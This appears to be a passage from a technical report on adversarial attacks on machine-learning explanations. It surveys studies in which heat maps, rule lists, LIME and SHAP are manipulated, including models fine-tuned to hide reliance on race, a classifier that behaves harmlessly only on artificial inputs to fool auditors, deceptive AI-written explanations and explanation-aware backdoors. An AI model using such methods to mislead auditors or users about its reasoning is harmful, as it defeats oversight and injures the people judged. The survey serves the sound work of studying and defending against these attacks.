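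Combining the lists mechanically can also give the wrong answer. The trainee's X-ray case belongs to S5 and S8. S5 includes A.1.1, A.2.1 and A.3, while S8 includes A.1 and A.2.1, so the attacks common to both are A.1.1 and A.2.1. That would exclude A.3, which here changes the label from Covid-19 to other pneumonia but keeps the original heat map. Yet this attack could also cause the wrong treatment, because the doctor uses both the label and the reason. The lists are more useful for suggesting attacks to consider than for ruling attacks out.

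Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's expertise is difficult to quantify. It also varies by input. A radiologist may be an expert on most chest scans but close to a trainee on scans that show a rare disease. A threat model that assumes high expertise leaves out her mistakes. A better specification would give the error rate of similar radiologists on similar scans, measured without the model's help.

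At the other end of the scale, S4 probably underestimates ordinary people. Vadillo and colleagues expect any attack to escape suspicion when the user has no expertise. But a loan applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring would still question a letter that rejected him for his high income. He also knows his own age, debts and employment, so at 58 he wouldn't believe he was rejected for being too young. Most applicants are closer to S6, because they know the facts about themselves well but know little about how the lender uses them.

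A reader learns from a heat map that part of the scan is important and that the model relied on it. A radiologist's expertise lets her check the first by looking at the scan, but not the second. If the model relied on a hospital's printed marker in the corner, but an attacker moved the heat map to a diseased part of the lung, the map would match her own judgement and she would have no reason to doubt it.

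Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the model therefore protect against different attacks. Subject knowledge lets readers recognize implausible explanations, but recognizing a plausible, unfaithful one requires some way to examine or test the model. The scheme puts both kinds of knowledge on one scale. Its entry for A.1.1 under S7 partly allows for this problem, because A.1.1 includes hiding a bias behind acceptable reasons. But Vadillo and colleagues connect that entry to ambiguous explanations, and an explanation can hide bias without being ambiguous.

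### Legal experts and a biased bail model

The strongest evidence that subject experts can be deceived in this way comes from criminal justice. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether experts in law and criminal justice would trust a bail model that used race and gender if its explanation omitted both. Vadillo and colleagues don't count this as an adversarial attack, because the attacker alters no input and instead writes a global explanation for an unchanged model.

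Lakkaraju and Bastani represent the reader as a function O(E), which is 1 if she trusts the model after seeing the explanation E and 0 if she doesn't. O*(B) is 1 if the model B deserves trust and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation is misleading if O(E) ≠ O*(B). This definition also covers explanations that make a good model look untrustworthy, although their experiment concerns a bad model that looks good.

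In one threat model, a reader's trust depends mainly on which features she sees in the explanation. She wants some features to appear, such as a defendant's earlier failures to attend court, and others, such as race, to be absent. She doesn't mind about the rest. She also expects the explanation to have high fidelity, meaning it predicts the same outcomes as the model in most cases. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two sets of rules can give the same predictions for different reasons.

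Suppose the loan model rejects everyone from one postcode and nobody else. The lender opened its branch there two years ago, so customers in that postcode have held their accounts for two years at most, while all its other customers have held theirs for at least three. The rule "reject applicants whose accounts are less than three years old" then agrees with the model on every application. Its fidelity is perfect, it sounds prudent, and it doesn't mention the postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases exist, so a reader can't conclude from a high fidelity score that the model avoids a prohibited feature.

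They also give a condition for less perfect cases. Let L be the share of cases in which two sets of predictions disagree. The condition is

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here E is the best unrestricted explanation of the model B. The term ε_R is the disagreement between B and the best model that satisfies the reader's rules about features. The term ε_A is the extra disagreement when an explanation of that substitute model has to satisfy the same rules. The reader will tolerate disagreement up to ε₊.

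Suppose that the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 4% of cases, ε_R is 3% and ε_A is 1%. An explanation without the prohibited features then disagrees with the model in at most 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 11% of cases. A reader who tolerates 15% disagreement would accept it. The 3% counts twice because the argument goes from the original model to its acceptable substitute and back. The better the permitted features predict the prohibited ones, the smaller ε_R is and the easier the deception.

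Lakkaraju and Bastani produced the explanation by adapting a method that summarises a model as a short list of if-then rules. They barred the prohibited features from the rules and added a term to the objective that favoured including the features readers wanted. The rest of the objective still favoured short rules that matched the model's predictions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used a list of rules as the "black box" so that people could judge its faults directly. One rule marked African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The misleading explanation omitted race and gender and included earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that the difference came from whether race and gender appeared.

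If the 9.8-fold figure compares the shares of experts who trusted the model, at most about 10% trusted it after seeing its real rules, since 9.8 times that share can't exceed 100%. That low share makes the ratio large, but it also confirms that the experts objected to the model when they knew how it worked. Their objection is better evidence that the model is untrustworthy than a declaration by researchers would be.

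The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the explanation was global and the attacker chose it freely. An attacker who can change only one person's application has much less control. The experiment measured trust in the model as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a judge would follow the model's recommendation about a particular defendant. A judge who knows the defendant's history might notice things that aren't in any rule list.

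The result bears most directly on S2, because a person who reads a global explanation is usually deciding whether to approve a model. It also bears on S3, where Vadillo and colleagues place predictions of reoffending, and on S7, because of the experts' knowledge. The experts knew which features a bail decision should use, so the attacker could tell which to show and which to hide. The explanation was specific and wrong about the model, and it did not rely on ambiguity about the defendants. Expertise in a subject can thus make a reader's expectations easier to predict, and an attacker can write an explanation to match them.

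### Altered highlights and deceptive text

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered Grad-CAM explanations of text classifications and found, in an experiment with 200 participants, that the altered explanations fooled people. This setting is closer to the heat maps of Vadillo and colleagues than the bail experiment is, because it also concerns feature attributions for particular predictions.

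Assigning the participants to a scenario is harder. Most people can judge whether a film review is favourable, but Vadillo and colleagues name sentiment analysis as an example of S7 because the texts can be ambiguous. The same people might have only medium expertise on a technical report. A result about text classification therefore supports a claim about experts only if the participants could classify the texts well without the model. A simple test would compare each participant's accuracy with no explanation, with an honest one and with a deceptive one.

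Schneider and colleagues also found that someone with some basic knowledge of the model can detect inconsistencies in the explanations without domain knowledge. In the bail study, experts with domain knowledge trusted a biased model when they saw a misleading description of it. The two studies used different explanations and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but both support treating domain knowledge and knowledge of the model separately. A hospital that wanted to protect its radiologists from misleading explanations might gain more from giving one engineer access to the model than from adding a second radiologist.

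Language models can also produce explanations as written arguments, which people may find easier to follow than highlighted words. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an MIT experiment in which participants recruited online worked with an AI system to rate the accuracy of statements. The AI generated all the feedback, some of it deliberately deceptive. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

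A.2.1 is the case of a false label accompanied by an argument for it. The result supports the claim by Vadillo and colleagues that an explanation can make a false output more persuasive, at least for readers like those in S4 and S5. The advantage over honest systems may arise because a writer who doesn't have to give the true reason can choose whichever reason sounds best, while an honest writer may have only a complicated reason to offer.

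The participants had to judge a statement about the world, and the AI's text gave them reasons to believe or doubt it. Unlike someone reading an explanation of a credit or hospital model, they didn't have to decide whether the text accurately described how the AI had reached its rating. Such text can mislead a reader about the facts even if it faithfully describes a bad calculation. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive deceptive arguments can be, but tells us less about whether people can recognise an unfaithful description of a model.

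The researchers did not tell participants about the deception until the end, so the setting is realistic for a user who has no reason to expect an attack, but less so for an auditor, whose job includes looking for one. The same reader may accept an explanation while processing a queue of applications and reject it during an investigation. A threat model should therefore specify how much the reader knows and whether she expects deception.

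In all three studies, the researchers supplied or directly altered the deceptive explanation, so they could choose whatever would mislead readers most. Someone who can only make small changes to a scan may be unable to produce the same explanation, so these experiments don't show that an outsider could deceive readers this way. The results are relevant to the lender, however, because it controls the explanations its customers receive.

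The gaps are largest for the medical examples that recur in the scheme. None of the three experiments gave trainees and radiologists the same manipulated scans, so the claim that only ambiguous scans will mislead a specialist rests on the definition of a specialist. A fair test would include clear and ambiguous scans, readers at several levels of training, and a group that saw the false label without an explanation. Without that last group, researchers could not tell whether the heat map added to the label's influence.

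S6 needs a different test, in which each person's areas of knowledge are known before the attacker chooses the false output. From the reptile example, we would expect people to accept errors within a familiar category and reject errors that cross categories. Neither the bail study nor the experiment with written statements tests that boundary. S1 doesn't require a test of belief, since nobody reads the explanation in time, but it does require evidence that people really use the system this way. If a content filter sends even 1% of its decisions to a moderator, the attacker has a reader to consider in those cases.

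S8 requires evidence about what people do, but the bail experts only reported whether they trusted a model, and the MIT participants only rated statements. A loan applicant could doubt the reason in a rejection letter and still act on it because he has no other information, or he could believe it and do nothing. To measure the harm, a study would have to record whether applicants later paid off a debt, changed jobs or appealed, and whether the false reason had led them to choose the wrong action. Vadillo and colleagues also suggest studying the model's confidence score, which may affect what people accept. In their X-ray examples, the score appears beside the label, so even a convincing heat map might fail to deceive a reader if the score is low.

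## When the attacker can change only the input

A loan applicant can alter the form but not the model or the code that explains its decisions. A patient who uploads a photograph of a mole to a screening service has the same access. These attackers can succeed only if an input they can submit produces the output they want, so a threat model has to define which inputs they can submit. Noppel and Wressnegger report that researchers who work on explanation attacks have studied this kind of access most often.

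### Limits on the altered input

Let x be the original input, x̃ the altered one and δ = x̃ − x the change. The most common limit is d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, which caps the distance between the two inputs at a fixed number ε. Papers usually measure the distance with one of four norms:

- L0: the number of features that change
- L1: Σ|δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2: √(Σδᵢ²), the straight-line distance
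- L∞: max|δᵢ|, the largest change to any one feature

The norms can disagree about which of two changes is smaller, as they do for the two altered loan applications that scored 0.02.

| Change to the form | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Income +0.03, debt −0.02 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.03 |

An L∞ limit of 0.035 permits only the joint change to income and debt, while an L1 limit of 0.045 permits only the change to debt.

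A mask m has a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for the rest. Noppel and Wressnegger write the condition as (x ≠ x̃) ∨ m = m, which holds when every feature that changes has a 1 in the mask. If the lender checks income and job tenure with the employer, the mask is (0, 1, 0) and the applicant can change only the debt figure. On an image, the mask might be a small square where someone can place a sticker. The threat model should specify who chooses the square, because an attacker who can pick the best spot is stronger than one who has to use a fixed one.

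Some attackers have to add the same δ to many inputs, or paste the same patch onto them, and succeed on all of them. Such a universal change is harder to find than one made for a single input, but the attacker can prepare it before seeing the inputs. It suits an attacker who uses a printed sticker, but a loan applicant with one form doesn't need it.

The threat model should state what the attacker knows and, for a black-box attacker, cap the number of queries. It should count predictions and explanations separately, because a service may return a prediction to everyone but an explanation only on request.

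### Small changes that people notice

Papers set a distance limit mainly so that nobody notices the change, but a norm weights all pixels equally, so changes of the same distance can differ in how visible they are. In a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, brightening all 50,176 pixels by one level out of 255 gives an L2 distance of √50,176 = 224. Brightening a single black pixel by 224 levels gives the same distance. Nobody would notice the first change, but the second would show up as a pale dot.

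An L∞ limit rules out the dot but doesn't measure how visible a pattern is. Stripes that differ by a few levels are easier to see on a clear sky than in fur. The limit can also rule out changes that people wouldn't notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel produces a large distance wherever there is a sharp edge, yet the picture looks the same.

For images, the structural similarity index (SSIM) is a common alternative. It compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows:

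SSIM(x, x̃) = (2μμ̃ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ̃² + c₁)(σ² + σ̃² + c₂))

Here μ and μ̃ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ² and σ̃² are their variances, s is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) use SSIM to check their attack in *EXIAA*, but they accept that visibility varies with the images and the viewer. An attack that depends on going unnoticed therefore needs to be tested with people, who should see the altered image on its own if the real recipient would.

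### How a tiny change can move the explanation

Consider a model with two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(x₂/0.001). The sine term adds a low but steep ripple. The gradient is (1, 10 cos(x₂/0.001)), so at x₂ = 0 it is (1, 10) and x₂ is the top feature in a gradient map. Moving x₂ to about 0.0016, where the sine peaks, raises the score by 0.01 and changes the gradient to (1, 0), which makes x₁ the top feature.

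What makes this possible is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives that records it. Adding up the changes along the straight line from x to x + δ gives

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

and therefore

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max‖H‖ × ‖δ‖

where the maximum is over the points on that line. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same kind of bound for any path between the two inputs, with the length of the path in place of ‖δ‖. In the ripple model, the only second derivative that isn't zero is −10,000 sin(x₂/0.001), which never exceeds 10,000 in size. The step is 0.00157, so the gradient can change by at most 15.7. It actually changes by 10, because the curvature is zero at the start and reaches its maximum only at the crest.

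The size of the gradient limits how fast the score can change, and the size of the Hessian limits how fast the gradient can change. A model can therefore have steady predictions and unstable gradient maps. High curvature makes a large change in the explanation possible but not certain. The linear loan model has zero curvature, so such a change is impossible there.

An attacker may want to keep the score exactly as it was. In the ripple model, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.00314 does this, and the gradient changes from (1, 10) to (1, −10). A reader of the signed scores would learn that raising x₂ lowers the score, when at the original input it raised it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe this case geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns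 quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. With n for the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d_g(p, p₀)

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near p and d_g is the shortest distance between the points along the surface. For two features, the surface is a wavy line. The two inputs with opposite gradients are 0.00314 apart in a straight line but about 0.020 apart along the wave. Inputs that look nearly identical can thus be far apart on the surface, which leaves room for very different explanations.

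Most of the image networks in these studies use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The class scores of such a network consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient jumps. The 2020 paper extends its bound to cover the kinks. Within each piece the second derivatives are zero, so the attacker gets no signal about which way to move the input. All three groups of white-box attackers discussed below therefore replaced the kinks with smooth curves during the search. Some defences reduce the curvature during training, although *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) warns that computing the full Hessian is usually infeasible.

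*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) adds that images are vulnerable because they have so many features. Its simplest example is a single unit q(w·x), where x is the input and w is a list of weights. Moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights are equal and w has Euclidean length 1, Σ|wᵢ| is about 388, so steps of 0.001 change w·x by about 0.39.

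The example shows how small steps accumulate, but an attack on a single unit can't change the ranking of its features. The unit's gradient always points along w, so the attack multiplies every score by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the scores by their total, which cancels that factor. Changing the ranking requires a network that combines several units with different weights.

The curvature argument applies to gradients, but other explanations of the same model can be much steadier. In the ripple model, x₂'s SHAP share is the height of the ripple minus its average, so the step to the crest changes it by only 0.01. LIME fits an almost flat line in x₂ if its altered copies of the input spread over many ripples. Whether the attack can work depends heavily on the explanation method and its settings, so a threat model needs to name both.

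### White-box attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) looked for the image change δ that moves the explanation furthest while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the predicted class stays the same. The attacker has the network's parameters and repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that alters the explanation most. One version lowered the rank of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the centre of the heat map, and a third shifted the scores into a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the heat map had moved to a cloud above it.

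The attacks were tested on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a network called SqueezeNet. They targeted explanations produced by simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input, and DeepLIFT passes scores back through the network layer by layer. The attacks damaged the explanations much more than random noise did, and integrated gradients resisted them best.

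But when random noise alone moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels, about 3% of the usual pixel range, the 1,000 top-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. By that measure, an attacker who knows nothing about the model could claim success. However, the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heat maps, so a reader might well have drawn the same conclusion from them. The result for the chosen region is harder to judge because Ghorbani and colleagues give examples but no average.

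Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to reproduce a particular explanation. In the notation of this report, their 2019 attack minimises

‖g(x̃) − r‖² + γ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where r is the target heat map, f gives the probabilities of all the classes, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. Preserving every probability is a stricter requirement than preserving the label, because a service that displays its confidence would reveal a large shift. In one demonstration, the heat map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it.

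For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs, using the heat map of another random photograph as the target. The network, VGG-16, gave every altered photograph its original label, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The new heat maps closely resembled the targets. Results were comparable on three other network designs. The attack also worked on methods that the curvature theorem doesn't cover, which pass scores back through the network by special rules.

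Their distance limit requires the change to be small, but the formula they minimise has no term for the size of the change. They measured the similarity of the images afterwards and inspected the results by eye. Small changes were enough in their trials, but we can't infer from this how often the attack would succeed under a limit fixed in advance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, set such a limit and also changed the label. Their attack minimises a prediction loss plus λ times the squared distance to a target heat map, subject to d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. In the main experiment the target was the original heat map, which makes this an explanation-preserving attack. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, and attacked four explainers:

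- a gradient map;
- class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM;
- RTS, a separate network trained to predict heat maps;
- MASK, which searches for a small area whose removal lowers the class score.

The attack produced the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases, but that rate doesn't take the heat map into account. Zhang and colleagues assessed the maps separately by dividing the area that the old and new highlights share by the total area they cover. Following a convention in object detection, they took 0.5 as the threshold for a plausible map. The averages exceeded 0.5 for every explainer and 0.9 for RTS. These averages don't show how many images had both the chosen label and a plausible map, and the convention doesn't establish what a doctor would accept.

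They also tried the attack on a competition-winning model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. The overlap scores exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. The medical task was realistic, but the evidence that the maps would pass is again their similarity to the originals.

Another test used a dual attack, in which the attacker chose both a random label and a random patch for the heat map to highlight. On ResNet-50, the altered CAM maps differed from their targets by an average of 0.04 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the original maps by 0.50. The gradient maps differed from their targets by 0.10 and from the originals by 0.16, so the attacker had much less control over them.

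Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are harder to control because changing the label also disturbs the gradient. They prove a related result for integrated gradients. If the original image serves as the reference, the altered image's scores add up to the change in the prediction, so their absolute values must add up to at least the size of that change. A similar sum rule prevented the loan applicant from keeping identical SHAP shares. However, users would see maps computed from an ordinary reference, such as a black image, and the proof doesn't directly set a minimum difference between two such maps.

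An attack on one explainer also worked poorly on the others. Images designed to preserve the MASK explanation changed the RTS map by 0.74 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack with no explanation target. An attacker who guesses the wrong explainer can therefore produce a more suspicious heat map than one who doesn't try to control it.

### Attacks that need only the service's outputs

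Attacks that work without access to the model predate the one Pesce and colleagues presented in November 2025. They describe theirs as far more practical than earlier attacks, all of which they say needed that access. But the survey by Baniecki and Biecek, which they cite, mentions attacks that don't need it, and *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) cites a black-box attack that Abdukhamidov and colleagues published in 2022.

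The attack, called eXIAA, uses only the model's predictions and explanations. Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a dog, with cat in second place. The attacker finds a photograph that the model confidently classifies as a cat and uses the explanation to identify the parts that count most towards that classification. The attacker then blends those parts faintly into the dog photograph. At the selected positions, the new value is (1 − α)x + αx̄, where x is the dog photograph, x̄ is the cat photograph and α is between 0.03 and 0.15. The rest of the image stays the same. The attack doesn't use repeated optimisation, and the attacker doesn't choose what the new explanation will highlight.

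With this formula, the distance can be compared with earlier work. Two pixel values can differ by at most 255, so α = 0.03 changes a value by at most 7.65 levels, close to the limit of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used. At α = 0.15, the change can reach 38 levels. The most dramatic results come from the higher settings and shouldn't be compared with the earlier results as if the limits were equal.

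Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-18 and ViT-B16. ViT-B16 is a transformer, a newer kind of network than those in the three white-box studies. The table shows how much the explanations from DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates SHAP for neural networks, changed at α = 0.03. A change of 100% means the differences add up to as much as the original scores.

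| Share of the other image's favourable features injected | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

The transformer's explanations were clearly more vulnerable. On ResNet-18, noise did better than the attack with 1% or 5% of the features at every value of α in the results table, so Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms noise at equal α is too broad. These exceptions matter because an attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer to inject few features. The attack also altered the images slightly more than the noise did, as measured by SSIM, so part of its advantage elsewhere may come from the larger change.

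The average change in the model's confidence in its original answer was usually less than 5 percentage points, and exceeded 10 only at high values of α. Those averages don't show what share of photographs kept their label. Ghorbani and colleagues discarded any altered image whose label had changed, but the blending formula in eXIAA has no such check. An attacker could add one, but it would require another query.

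The "single-step" attack also requires queries beyond that step. To find the most convincing cat, the attacker has to run the model on a collection of cat photographs, which takes 1,000 queries for 1,000 photographs. The attacker can do this in advance and reuse the result whenever cat comes second. Trying several values of α and comparing the explanations takes more queries, and a threat model for this attack should count them all.

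### Which assumptions would hold against a deployed service

All four groups attacked models that they ran themselves. The table lists what each attacker could do.

| | Ghorbani and colleagues | Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Pesce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | L∞ | None in the formula | L∞, or spatial distortion in one version | Depends on α |
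| Features within reach | All pixels | All pixels | All pixels | All pixels, but the attack alters only a selection |
| Same change for many inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Knowledge | Model and explainer | Model and explainer | Model and explainer | Predictions and explanations |
| Queries to a service | None, with a copy of the model | None, with a copy of the model | None, with a copy of the model | No cap |

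A white-box attacker needs a copy of the model, which is realistic when a service runs a publicly available one. Zhang and colleagues downloaded their skin-lesion classifier from a public repository, and a clinic or an app developer could do the same. For a private model, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could train a substitute on the service's answers and derive the explainer from it, but they left this for later work. The altered image would then have to fool both the real model and its explainer, and their results show that an attack on one explainer easily fails on another.

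eXIAA avoids the need for a copy but requires generous outputs. The attacker needs the probability of the second-place class and a score for every colour value of every pixel. A research tool might return all of this. A lender's rejection letter, with a decision and a few reasons, returns neither. A service that displays a coarse heat map falls in between, and Pesce and colleagues did not test whether such a map is detailed enough to select the right features.

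The altered input also has to reach the model intact. An app user who uploads an image file controls its pixels, but the service may shrink or compress the file first. In a hospital, the scanner produces the image, so an attacker would have to alter it between the scanner and the model. A loan form may accept only whole amounts, which rules out some of the changes a gradient-based attack would make.

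Software may also detect altered images that people miss. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that smooths the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught about 99% of the images from their basic attacks on MASK and RTS. When they included the smoothing in the attack's objective, detection fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS. An attacker can therefore usually evade the detector if they know about it, but probably not if they know only the classifier and explainer.

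These conditions are easiest to meet when a service accepts image uploads, processes them predictably, and runs a public model with a standard explainer. An attacker can then prepare the whole attack offline and send a single image. The loan applicant is in a much weaker position because she doesn't know the model, can change only a few figures that the lender may check, and might get one decision a month to learn from.

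## When the attacker controls the model, the data or the explanation

The attacker may be the model's owner, who can use explanations to mislead the people who rely on them. A lender with something to hide, for example, has no interest in accurate explanations and may deceive loan applicants or auditors. This is unusual in work on adversarial examples, where the owner normally wants correct predictions and defends them against outsiders, such as an applicant who falsifies a form.

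*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) defines a setting as adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposed interests. A developer debugging her own model gains nothing by deceiving herself, but a lender wants a rejected applicant to accept the decision. The lender also chooses the explanation method and its settings, and there is often no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with, so the lender can mislead people even if the calculation is correct.

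Parties other than the lender can also have this kind of access. Baniecki and Biecek mention outsourced training, where a contractor could tamper with a model before delivering it. The lender would then be a victim too. A threat model should therefore specify who holds the training data, the model's parameters and the explanation code.

### What the altered system must keep the same

An attacker who alters a model usually has to keep it working, or tests before deployment will expose the change. Noppel and Wressnegger define two versions of this condition. With F for the original classifier, F̃ for the altered one and acc for the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right, they are:

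- ε-accuracy: acc(F) − acc(F̃) ≤ ε
- ε-agreement: 1 − P[F(x) = F̃(x)] ≤ ε

ε-accuracy limits the loss of accuracy, and ε-agreement limits how often the original and altered classifiers give different answers. Suppose both classifiers approve or reject the same 1,000 loan applications. The original is wrong only on applications 1 to 100, and the altered one is wrong only on applications 101 to 200. Both are 90% accurate, so the altered classifier satisfies ε-accuracy even at ε = 0. But they disagree on all of the first 200 applications, so it satisfies ε-agreement only if ε is at least 0.2.

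Agreement with the original model is a stricter condition than similar accuracy. An altered classifier can lose a correct answer only by changing it, so on the same inputs its accuracy can't fall by more than the rate of disagreement. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee a low rate of disagreement, as the 200 applications show. A prediction-preserving attack needs agreement, because with similar accuracy alone those 200 applicants could still get a different decision. A regulator who receives only the altered model can't measure agreement, because she has no original to compare it with.

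Agreement also depends on which inputs are compared. Noppel and Wressnegger define it over the whole feature space, which includes loan applications nobody would submit, such as one where a month's income exceeds the year's. Experiments usually measure it on realistic test data. A model can match the original's predictions on all real applications but behave differently on impossible ones, and one of the best-known attacks on LIME and SHAP works this way.

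### Fine-tuning a network to change its heat maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who discovers that his income model relies on race. He doesn't fix the model. He trains it a little further so that its explanations no longer show the problem, and then submits it to a regulator. The extra training minimises

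classification loss + λ × explanation loss

This resembles the weighted sums used to attack inputs, but the training changes the model instead of the input. The attacker needs the model's parameters, training data and the explanation method, all of which a developer has. Unlike the attacks on single images in the previous section, this attack affects the explanations of inputs the attacker has never seen.

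Heo and colleagues altered three image networks trained on ImageNet. One version of the attack moved the heat map to the border of the picture, whatever the picture showed. They tested it on 10,000 validation images and counted a success when the map came within an empirically chosen threshold of the target. The table gives the results for networks altered to fool Grad-CAM.

| Network | Heat maps moved to the border | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
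|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

All three altered networks are ε-accurate at ε = 0.02, but the accuracies only loosely limit how often each network agrees with its original. The two versions of ResNet50 must agree wherever both are right, which is at least 50.3% of images, and they can agree on at most 98.1%. Showing that this attack preserves predictions would require counting the images on which the original and altered networks agree.

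Producing a specific false explanation was harder. Heo and colleagues made composite pictures of elephants and fire engines and tried to swap the explanations for the two classes. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores back through the network, the swap worked on about 95% of 200 test pictures for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121. With Grad-CAM, it worked on only 4% for one class and none for the other.

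Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what the network relies on, which could have made the new heat maps faithful. On one altered DenseNet121, they disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the prediction worsened. The pixels that the original map ranked highest still mattered about as much as before, while those that the new map ranked highest mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The new map was therefore wrong about the altered network as well as the original.

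The check matters because a model's explanation can change while its decisions stay the same. In the earlier example of a lender that rejects everyone from one postcode, the rule "reject accounts less than three years old" gives the same decision on every application. If the lender retrained its model to use account age, the explanation would change from postcode to account age and would be faithful, but the lender would still reject the same people. An auditor who looks only for a prohibited feature in the explanation would miss this, even if the lender reported everything truthfully.

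Running a second explanation method can expose the attack. When Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM maps to the border, the attack also met their criterion for success on LRP for fewer than 6% of images in all three networks. Attacks designed for LRP carried over to Grad-CAM in 42.1% of images on ResNet50 but only 0.8% on VGG19. An attacker who expected both methods could try to include both in the training objective, which these experiments did not test. Adding random noise to the parameters didn't undo the attack. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image, was much harder to fool. Producing a visually convincing result lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked answers) by about 10 percentage points, enough to show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

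Developers can do something similar by accident. Some train a network on reference explanations, for instance to make it rely on an animal and not on the grass behind it. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles the attack, and ask whether such a network stops using the grass or just learns to produce maps that leave it out. An auditor would want the pixel test in either case.

A model with a secret trigger, like the one in the earlier loan example, has a backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek list three explanation-aware kinds, in which the trigger changes the explanation, the prediction, or both. These match the types of attack described earlier. ε-accuracy and ε-agreement offer little protection against backdoors. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the model can misbehave on every such input and still agree with the original model on 99.99% of all inputs.

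Attackers often plant ordinary backdoors by poisoning the training data. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger considered it an open question how important poisoning is for attacks on explanations. One known approach surrounds each targeted input with poisoned examples, which takes substantial resources even for a few targets.

### A biased model that behaves well on artificial inputs

Many of the altered copies on which LIME and SHAP query a model look artificial. LIME changes each feature separately, so a copied loan form might have a monthly income that contradicts the annual one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier e that treats such forms differently:

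e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model that the lender wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one. A third model, trained on real records and altered copies of them, classifies each input as real or altered. Applicants get the biased decisions from f, while the explainer mostly measures ψ.

The attacker needs a sample of real data and must know what kind of explainer the auditor will use. The auditor can run the explainer with her own software and still get a misleading result. Noppel and Wressnegger classify this attack as system manipulation, but the manipulated system looks like a single model to an auditor with query access.

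Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime describes US communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased model used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The table shows how often the attack moved importance from that feature to a harmless one when ψ used only one feature.

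| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with the biased model in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

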